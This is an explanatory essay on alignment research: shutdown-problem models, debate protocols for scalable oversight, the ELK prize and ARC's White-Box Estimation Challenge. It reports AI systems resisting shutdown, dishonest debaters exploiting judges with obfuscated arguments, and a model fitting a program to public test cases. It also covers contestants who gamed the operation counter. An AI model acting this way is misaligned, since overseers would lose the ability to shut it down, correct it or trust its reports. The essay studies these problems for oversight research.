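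Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The figures of 11% and 17% don't mean that the agents collected more coins overall. How much the difference matters probably depends on the job. A coding agent that finishes a task and stops may lose little, but an agent that manages a warehouse for years would lose more if it didn't care whether it was still running next month.

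### What each version assumes about the machine

The versions share a button and a worry, but they describe quite different machines:

| | Soares and colleagues | Off-switch game | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine wants | To maximise a utility function that may contain mistakes | To do what is best for the human | Anything, if its preferences meet the conditions |
| What a press is | An event that changes which utility function applies | Evidence about what the human wants | An event that ends the machine's life |
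| What the human is like | Presses the button with some probability | Chooses according to her own preferences, perhaps with errors | Presses the button with some probability |
| What researchers can change | The utility function | The machine's uncertainty | The machine's preferences |

The off-switch game makes the strongest assumption about the machine's motives. In the game, the machine sincerely tries to do what is best for people and knows that it might be wrong, which is already much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The game shows that even a well-meaning machine may bypass its supervisors if it is too confident or if they make too many mistakes. Thornley's theorems also cover machines with bad motives, but he has to assume that a machine has stable and fairly consistent preferences, and it isn't clear how far this is true of current language models.

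The shutdown problem and the off-switch game are closer mathematically than they look. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a human whose preferences it must learn. Each action comes with a setting for whether to shut down, and the machine can block or cause its own shutdown. The off-switch game's result depends on the machine being able to defer to the human, which the usual form of the shutdown problem doesn't allow.

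The off-switch game and Thornley's theorems both leave out the heavy machinery in the 2015 building-site example and treat a machine that shuts down as off. *Human Control* (2023) separates the machine's decision to obey from whether the machine and any agents it has created have actually shut down, since a machine could obey every request and still leave copies of itself running.

In the theorists' models, the agent always knows what the shutdown button does. A real agent could misunderstand the instruction even if it had ideal preferences about how long it runs. Some leading AI models may have done so when they kept working despite a shutdown warning.

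## Oversight as a problem in complexity theory

Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisors, resembles a situation that complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem or check a solution. In an interactive proof, a judge with little computing time questions a powerful prover, who may be lying, and has to decide whether to believe a claim. The judge is like the human supervisor, and the prover is like the AI system.

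### What a limited judge can check

Theorists usually limit the judge to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Exponential time grows much faster. If each extra digit doubles the work, a 100-digit question is beyond any computer.

P contains the problems that such a judge can solve alone. NP contains those for which it can check a solution that someone else supplies, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than filling one in. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time, such as finding the best first move in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A prover could tell the judge that move, but the judge would have no obvious way to check it, because the move is good only if it leads to a win against every possible reply.

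In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted prover. But his method needs an exact description of the computation, such as the code of a program, and nobody has such a description of how a person decides whether a clause in a contract is fair. One can only show the person the clause and record the answer. Theorists represent this kind of judgment with an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that can consult an oracle. Oversight therefore needs a result that relativizes, meaning that it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle.

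### The debate game

Adding a second prover makes such a result possible. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system wins and the other loses, and training strengthens whatever wins. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case the best way to win is to tell the truth.

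"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of what could be said about either place. Each reply only has to defeat the previous one, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

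To prove something about the game, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with an algorithm H that takes polynomial time and makes no errors. If only one debater speaks, the question is whether there is a statement x that H accepts, which gives NP. If an opponent may reply, the question is whether there is an x that H accepts whatever the reply y. With more rounds, this becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

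where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Call the debaters Alice and Bob, as the theorists do. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob says, and otherwise Bob can win whatever Alice says. A textbook theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has this form, so with best play a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them. The proof takes only a few lines, because complexity theorists had already done the difficult part.

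### A game worked by hand

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Alice has to say how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose she says seven. She must then say how many there are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice divides that half again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Bob's choice |
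|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | none at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that the counts for each pair of halves add up to the claim above them, and then that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the false count in a different half, but Bob would have challenged that half instead. If she had said six and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have won.

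The same game for the numbers up to about a billion takes only 30 rounds, and the judge still tests a single number. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he needs the correct count for ranges of hundreds of millions of numbers. If the range is large enough, no real system could count the primes in it. Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so their theorem doesn't account for how much computation an honest debater needs.

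### What honesty costs

If the honest debater needs far more computing than a liar, the liar may win in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore reformulated the problem as doubly-efficient debate. The honest side must be able to win with polynomial computing, not much more than it would need to solve the problem alone, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than the debaters, and the number of questions put to a person must not grow with the length of the task.

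In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points out one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can win without a long counterargument. In the same way, a person supervising a long contract might read only the disputed sentence. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge questions separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers. With language models, this only requires rerunning the model without the earlier messages.

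The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. A patient person must be able to check the whole written argument, even though nobody will, and the debaters must accurately predict what that person would say about any step.

Since people don't always agree, the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and excludes one, claiming that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in such estimates must not add up to a different conclusion, so the theorists require that if every estimate is off by at most δ, the probability of a yes at the end changes by less than Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the task.

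The number of judgements can be very large even though it doesn't grow. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorists presumably weren't trying to make this number small, but a developer would have to reduce it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step is impractical for many of the tasks that people most want to supervise. In the prime-counting game, Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes, which takes much less work. But in 2020 the alignment researcher Beth Barnes described how a liar can exploit this, and the problem also arose in her experiments.

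Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Quick tests show that it isn't, without finding its factors. If it isn't prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 89, so Alice divides those numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows one of her claims is false, but has to say which one. For 8,051, he can search and find 83. For the product of two secret 300-digit primes, neither debater can find the factor, and much of modern encryption depends on how hard this is.

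Barnes called such arguments obfuscated. If Alice makes ten claims in each round of a six-round debate and Bob guesses which to challenge, he will reach the flaw about once in a million debates. The judge can't dismiss the argument as suspicious, because an honest Alice could make the same argument about a number that really is prime.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The protocol compares his estimate for that claim with his estimates for its parts, and Alice gains points if he was inconsistent in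 the direction she named. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

For the number with secret factors, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a claim at random and bets that it is true, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would have to know where the factor is.

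This protection also helps a dishonest Bob, who can say the same thing about a number that is prime. He is then completely wrong about the number but only 0.1 away from the truth on each claim. After further divisions, his error on any one claim may be too small for training to detect.

The theorists therefore require an honest argument to be stable. A division into smaller claims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that the question is whether most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change the answer, so ρ is 4.

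The main theorem has a part for honest provers and a part for dishonest ones:

- If Alice can find a stable division and answer every smaller claim correctly, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of times the debate divides a claim.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who uses somewhat more computing than she does and limits her average to a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

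The limit on dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, so although Alice may lose with a true but unstable argument, instability doesn't let a false argument win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if the conditions for honest provers almost always hold, Alice will answer nearly every question correctly when she uses her best strategy against a Bob who responds well to it.

With six divisions, the guaranteed reward is only about 1 in 16,000 if ρ is 4 and 1 in 10 million if ρ is 10. Bob's computation also grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each division. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice can divide a question into only a few parts at a time.

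### Theorists who joined from outside

Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and repaired an error in the first version of the 2025 theorem. The original definition of stability limited errors in conditional probabilities, the chance that one claim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version limits errors in the probability of each claim on its own. The three became co-authors of a revised paper in July 2026. They could correct a central result from outside the original team because it was a theorem with a stated proof, which gave them much more to check than a vaguer claim about oversight would have.

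Other contributors had made their names in complexity theory or cryptography. Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, who helped prove a theorem about checking proofs by reading only a few bits, and Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa worked on Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), *Debate is efficient with your time*. The paper counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If one debater writes down the value of every part of a circuit with a million parts, and the other points to one mistake, the judge needs to read about 23 bits.

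Their paper also gives complexity theorists a reason to study debate. A proof that some problem in NP with n-bit inputs requires the judge to read at least log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for the problem has at least 8n parts. The best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n, so this would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

An outside solver can also reject the way insiders have framed a problem. Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer at MIT, co-wrote the work on efficient interactive proofs that inspired doubly-efficient debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They return to a single prover. Another team had proved that this can't work for every computation with an oracle, because the judge must check all the oracle's answers if the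 result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, so the judge can check only a sample. They argue that this assumption is natural for human judgement, since a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn wouldn't mean much.

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 paper, the debate papers of 2023 and 2025, and the paper with Szegedy and Newman. Researchers from outside alignment did important work on the problem, but over eight years alignment researchers kept restating it when they found that an earlier version had left something out.

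### Experiments with judges

The theorems describe an ideal judge, so researchers have to test separately whether debate helps real ones. Irving and colleagues started with a small program that recognised handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. They also had two debaters who could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels to the program, after one had committed to the true digit and the other to a false one. The program's accuracy rose to 88.9%. It was 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, because the liar could then change its lie during the game.

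Many of the successful lies led the program to classify the digit as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, which probably helped the liar because an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space that showed a digit was not an 8.

Later experiments used language. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a text that the judges had not read. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was correct only half the time. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

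In these experiments the debaters knew something that the judge didn't. Irving and colleagues had recommended this as a substitute for debaters who reason better than the judge, but it is an easier test, because a debater can often settle a dispute by quoting the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped model judges answer reading questions about a text they couldn't see. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, such as mathematics, results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which builds on the stability condition, describes the earlier results only as some evidence that debate helps certain limited model judges.

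The experiments do not confirm the theorems. They show that real judges can benefit from hearing both sides, but they do not show that honesty wins when the debaters reason much better than the judge and have trained for a long time to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### How well the assumptions hold

The most doubtful assumption is probably that the judge is reliable. A skilled liar can steer a debate towards topics where the judge consistently makes mistakes. The protocol for varying judgements doesn't solve this, because it treats people's average judgement as correct. Asking several people helps only if they make different mistakes, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated. Irving and colleagues also worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion.

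Whether a question divides into checkable steps depends on the subject. Evidence about a drug comes from many studies, and a few errors may not matter. A mathematical proof is extremely unstable because one bad step can make it fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts in a form that a computer can check and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would not resolve arguments in ordinary language that depend on a single step. UK AISI expects most practical tasks to include at least one such step, for example interpreting the question correctly at the start.

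Small steps can also be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a person checking one inference in a proof that uses terms the person has never seen, and they admit that readers will probably feel uneasy about this. Participants in Ought's experiment often disagreed about whether a single step of an argument was valid, even though the material was only film reviews.

The theorems also assume that the debaters play well, and training may not produce debaters who do. The 2025 theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure in the proof would need to know the correct answers already. Irving and colleagues describe another way for training to fail, in which both systems learn to be honest, gradually forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a system that starts lying again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several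 times for each time Alice is trained, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

In principle, developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked, because dishonest answers should push it below a known level. But this holds only if Bob is a strong opponent. If he is poorly trained, Alice can score well with false answers, and the developers would have to work out whether a better opponent would have caught her.

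## Alignment questions posted as contests

Most alignment proposals don't come with a proof that others can check for errors, so organizers who offer prizes for them need another way to choose winners. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejected a proposal if somebody could describe a case in which it would fail. The AI Alignment Awards later left the decision to a panel of judges, and in 2026 ARC ran a contest in which a computer scored programs.

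### A diamond and a camera

ARC's 2022 contest was about a puzzle called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu had published in December 2021. In the puzzle, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. People approve its plans if the predicted pictures show the diamond in place. But a thief could take the diamond and put photographs of it in front of the cameras. The system's internal calculations might represent the theft, since this would help it predict other things, while the people watching would see only a diamond.

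Suppose the developers train an additional component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could do equally well on these cases by translating what the system has worked out about the vault or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two methods give different answers about the photograph but the same answers in every case that people can check, so the training doesn't determine which one the reporter will learn.

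ARC asked for training methods that would reliably produce the translator. It judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation that nobody could rule out in which the training would produce the other reporter. For example, someone might propose penalizing complicated reporters, hoping that translating is simpler than imitating a person. The counterexample is a system that represents the world so differently from people that translating its calculations would be more complicated. Whoever raises this objection doesn't have to show that such a system is likely.

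ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 entrants $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. None of the entries solved the problem, but ARC was paying for ideas that made progress against the known objections.

This way of judging needs no computer and no dangerous AI system, and solvers can look for counterexamples to their own ideas before submitting them. But somebody still has to decide whether a counterexample is plausible, and ARC had to read every proposal and think about how it might fail. The rule is also very strict, because a single plausible counterexample rules out a method that would work for nearly every system anyone is likely to build. This makes sense if a single failure could be catastrophic, but it may exclude methods that would help in practice.

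### Essays for a panel

The AI Alignment Awards, which Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez announced in November 2022, asked for written entries on the shutdown problem and goal misgeneralisation. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that agrees with the intended one during training but not elsewhere. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

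Experts in alignment judged the entries, and an early version of Thornley's theorems about shutdown was among the winners. Most of the theorems show why the problem is hard and offer no training method to refute. A panel could still see that they were useful, while ARC's rule could not have been used to judge them.

However, entrants can't check their work against a panel's judgement before submitting it. This especially disadvantages outside solvers, who don't know what alignment researchers already consider obvious or hopeless. Judges may also disagree about how much a result is worth, as Thorstad and Thornley do about the first theorem.

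### From human control to random networks

A computer can score entries only if the question has a numerical answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* starts from the question of whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in any unusual situation. It restates this question several times to arrive at the contest's task, which is to estimate the average outputs of a neural network with random weights.

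The first restatement replaces "undermining human control" with the verdict of a detector. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a program C that returns 1 if an output of the system M looks catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. C could be a team of AI models that investigates each output. If D is a distribution of inputs x, the number to estimate is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

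Developers could train the system to lower the share of inputs that lead to a catastrophe, while searching for input distributions that raise it. But a system cleverer than the detector might find ways to fool it. The contest doesn't address that problem, though ARC has separate ideas about it.

The next restatement is to estimate this number when catastrophes are too rare to appear in tests. Neyman and colleagues think it should be possible to do this using the structure of the system. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if an output meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can measure each condition separately and estimate the chance from about three million runs, instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed without that knowledge.

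Real networks will have much more complicated structure, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it. It wants an algorithm that calculates the estimate from a formal explanation of the network, perhaps one as long as the network itself. ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture, still partly informal, that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing.

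Doing this is hard even for tiny trained networks, so ARC started with networks before training, when their weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this with a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step would be to update the estimate as training changes the network, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how this step might work. Developers would monitor training to detect new structure, use it to improve the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

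This restatement changes the problem the most. A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no hidden aims and no reason to behave differently during a test. Contestants also estimate an average rather than the chance of a rare event. ARC is betting that methods for the easier problem will lead to methods for the harder one.

### An average without any runs

The contest is based on a method from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's width is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

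The simplest way to estimate a neuron's average output is to run the network on many random inputs, but in the first layer the average can be calculated exactly. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum of its inputs is also normally distributed, with a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the neuron outputs this sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

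The next layer is more difficult because its inputs are no longer normally distributed or independent. Wu and colleagues approximate the distribution of these inputs with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones measure how much the values vary and how they vary together, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order K, without running the network on any input.

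This works well for wide networks because a sum of many small contributions is close to normal. For a network of width n and fixed depth, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², where ε is the typical error the user will accept. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers networks that use a polynomial in place of the rule about negative totals. For networks that use the rule itself, the evidence is experimental. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than 1% of the computing.

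The advantage was greater for rare events. Sampling with N runs is almost useless for estimating a probability far below 1/N. With about the same amount of computing, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. This supports ARC's bet, since the method for averages also helped with rare events, the problem ARC cares about, though only in random networks.

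The method's main weakness is that it loses accuracy as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to how much the outputs vary, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Under this bound, a deeper network has to be wider to guarantee the same accuracy. ARC was confident that someone could improve on the method, so it launched the contest in May 2026.

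### Keeping score

ARC ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest company AIcrowd. Entrants, who didn't need to know anything about alignment, submitted a program that receives a network's weights and estimates each neuron's average output. In *predicting a network without running*, a participant who writes as jamesrahenry explains the task to general readers as looking at the weights and guessing what the averages would be after a billion runs.

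According to AIcrowd, the score for each network is

s = MSE × max(f, C/B)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the program's estimates and the reference values for the last layer. The organisers obtained those reference values by running the network a huge number of times. C is the number of arithmetic operations the program used, and B is the number in its budget. The floor f stops a program from winning with a poor estimate that takes almost no computing. The final score is the average over many networks, and the lowest score wins.

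If a program that relies on plain random sampling uses half as many runs, C halves but the squared error doubles, so its score stays the same until C reaches the floor. Entrants therefore couldn't win just by doing more or less sampling and had to get more accuracy out of each operation.

The contest page gives the floor f as 0.5, but the scores participants reported for Phase 1, the first round with prizes, fit a floor of 0.1. One program used 11% of its budget, had a squared error of 12.2 × 10⁻⁷ and scored 1.33 × 10⁻⁷. Another used most of its budget, had about an eighth of the error and scored slightly better, at 1.23 × 10⁻⁷.

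The organisers counted operations instead of measuring time, so that faster hardware or better-optimised code would give no advantage. Programs that exceeded the budget were scored as if they had estimated zero everywhere. As in the antibody contest, entrants could practise on public data, but the prizes would depend on results on networks that nobody had seen.

ARC allowed any method, including sampling, because it ultimately wants whichever works best. It strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

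### Sampling does best

The organisers changed the networks twice:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Depth divided by width | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Prizes | none | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In the warm-up round, the best programs seemed to be variants of ARC's own method, combined with small trained networks that corrected its estimates. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks four times as deep for the next round. ARC knew its method worked poorly on deeper networks and hoped the change would encourage people to find better ways of reasoning from the weights.

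AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the programs that did best in Phase 1 tended to use variations of sampling. The private evaluation that would decide the prizes was still in progress then, so this describes the general pattern, not the final ranking.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), by jamesrahenry, collects the explanations of methods that entrants posted on the contest's forum. These explanations are the entrants' own claims, and the census is far from complete. One entrant examined 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten the entrant's own, nearly all of them undocumented. Someone competing for the highest score has little reason to publish a good method before the contest ends.

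According to the census, methods like ARC's failed because small errors in each layer's averages carried into the next and built up over 32 layers. One team found that ARC's method with third-order cumulants was 46 times better than its comparison method at 4 layers but only 1.3 times better at 32. With fourth-order cumulants, the method ran out of memory.

The successful programs improved on random sampling in several ways, such as choosing inputs more evenly. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so the program can calculate the effect of size exactly and only has to sample directions. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 directions, which mathematicians had designed to be spread very evenly. Many programs also looked for neurons that almost always output zero and skipped the calculations involving them.

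These programs used the weights mainly to reduce the computation each run needed, and still estimated the averages by running the network. This was a reasonable way to win the contest, but it would not help much with ARC's original question. Phase 1 allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of a network, too few to reveal a very rare catastrophe, however evenly a program chose the inputs.

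### Suspicious scores

ARC had warned that entrants would be able to cheat the program that counted operations, for example by changing numbers in its memory. One less obvious problem in Phase 1 was that the library that counted operations counted only about half the work in one unusual type of calculation. According to an update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant who had used this in a high-scoring program reported it and didn't choose that program as a final entry.

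The update also describes two entries that topped the public ranking with errors far smaller than any published method could explain. Both disappeared from the ranking after the organisers rescored the entries, and nobody has publicly explained how they worked. The new top entry's squared error was about a fifth of the lowest that teams had achieved with the evenly spread directions, and its author hadn't published the method either.

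An entrant could also have fitted a program to the public networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers replied that they ran every program on 50 public and 50 private networks, partly to compare its performance on the two sets.

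Scoring is therefore less automatic than it seems. The organisers of the 2022 contest had to judge whether a counterexample was plausible, and those of this one had to judge whether a very good score was real.

### Wider networks and stricter rules

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjectured that, with third-order cumulants, the limit on the error is proportional to (L/n)³. This quantity fell from 1/512 in Phase 1 to about 1/262,000 in Phase 2, so the limit could be 512 times lower. Sampling gains no similar advantage, because each run takes more compute and the larger budget still allows only about 65,000 runs.

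Measurements by jamesrahenry are consistent with this. At a width of 256 and a depth of 32, a method that calculated from the weights was about as accurate as plain random sampling with the same amount of compute. At a width of 1,024, it was still more accurate at a depth of 48. But the better programs in Phase 1 had about a third of the error of plain sampling, so the calculation would have to do more than beat plain sampling to compete with them.

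The contest is still fair, since anyone could still use sampling, but the new shape shows how much a problem statement can influence which solvers succeed. The 32-layer networks rewarded people who knew how to choose sample points well, while the wider, shallower ones may reward people who know how to approximate distributions. ARC can't tell from the score alone which shape better represents the trained networks it eventually wants to study.

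The organisers also tightened the rules about code. In Phase 1, programs could do calculations outside the counting library, and the organisers counted the time these took against the budget. In Phase 2, programs could use only the library and ordinary Python code to control it, which could run for at most 0.4 seconds per network. The organisers banned compiled code, parallel processes and any interference with the counting. Automated checks examined every entry, sometimes with help from AI agents, and a person reviewed any cases that remained unclear.

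Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant on the forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November. Phase 1 could not show whether ARC's approach fails in general or only when networks are deep and narrow. The Phase 2 results may help answer this by showing whether a method that calculates from the weights beat the best sampling programs on the new networks.

### A separate prize for ideas

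The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated that the highest-scoring program might teach it little, so it set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the algorithmic contribution it judged best. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) explain that this prize is for the method that most improves understanding of how to estimate from the weights. ARC was less interested in programs that depended heavily on sampling, carefully tuned constants or code that nobody could follow.

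The two types of prize worked together. ARC planned to start with the explanations of the highest-scoring programs and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas had improved performance the most, which the score didn't measure. Using the scores to narrow down the reading would take less of the experts' time than the 2022 contest, where ARC had to think about every proposal. But a promising idea could rank too low for anyone to read about it.

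One such idea may have come from a team called Puffi. Its program used a technique from cosmology to estimate fourth-order effects without storing them in full. In the team's tests, this reduced the error of ARC's third-order method by 77% at a depth of 32. The error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread sampling, and the program scored far below the leaders. ARC favours this type of work in its guidelines, and the prize gave the team a reason to explain it.

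### Language models as entrants' assistants

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked, and said it held the contest partly to find out how far the models could get. A clear score makes this easy to try, because a model can change a program, check whether the score improves and repeat. ARC was unsure whether it would learn anything general from programs written mostly by models.

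The guidelines for the algorithmic prize asked entrants to say how much they had relied on models, and to label their explanation as a guess if they didn't know why a program worked. Without this rule, a model could easily have written a convincing explanation of a method it had found by trial and error.

Several participants described heavy use of AI models. One used billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and reported not editing any code by hand. This entrant suspected that many teams arrived at similar methods partly because they had asked similar models. If so, the contest may have explored fewer approaches than the number of entries suggests. Lakhani and colleagues found that the variety of solvers' interests mattered on InnoCentive, and entrants who all consult the same few models may be less varied than they appear.

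Another entrant had a second model check the work and found that the first had fitted its program to the public test cases. In a third case, a participant listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author of a program with an elaborate trained component that used 61% of the computing the organisers charged for. Removing the component hardly changed the estimates. Because the score measured only how well the whole program worked, the participant could not tell from it that most of the computing was wasted.

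### Trying to define "mechanistic"

ARC needed the prize for ideas because nobody had a formal definition of a mechanistic method. During the contest, its researchers were also looking for a property that a computer could check instead. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes how that search went.

When a program estimates an average by random sampling, its squared error with N runs is proportional to 1/N. The sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better, so that the sum would stay finite. They hoped it might then be enough to search for methods with a finite sum, a purely mathematical property that AI systems can work on much more easily.

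They found methods like this for several types of problem. But after about six months, as they were preparing to publish, a joint project between OpenAI and ARC in which an internal OpenAI model was used produced a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture. The researchers confirmed the counterexample with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The original conjecture is very likely false as well. With a precise conjecture, people only had to decide whether it was the right one, whereas in the ELK contest they had to decide whether a counterexample was plausible.

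Hilton and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which sample at evenly spread points, often have a finite total too, although they aren't mechanistic. Phase 1 of the contest had a similar weakness, since entrants got good scores by spreading their sample points more evenly. Beating random sampling can be a useful hint that a method is mechanistic, but it doesn't define what "mechanistic" means.

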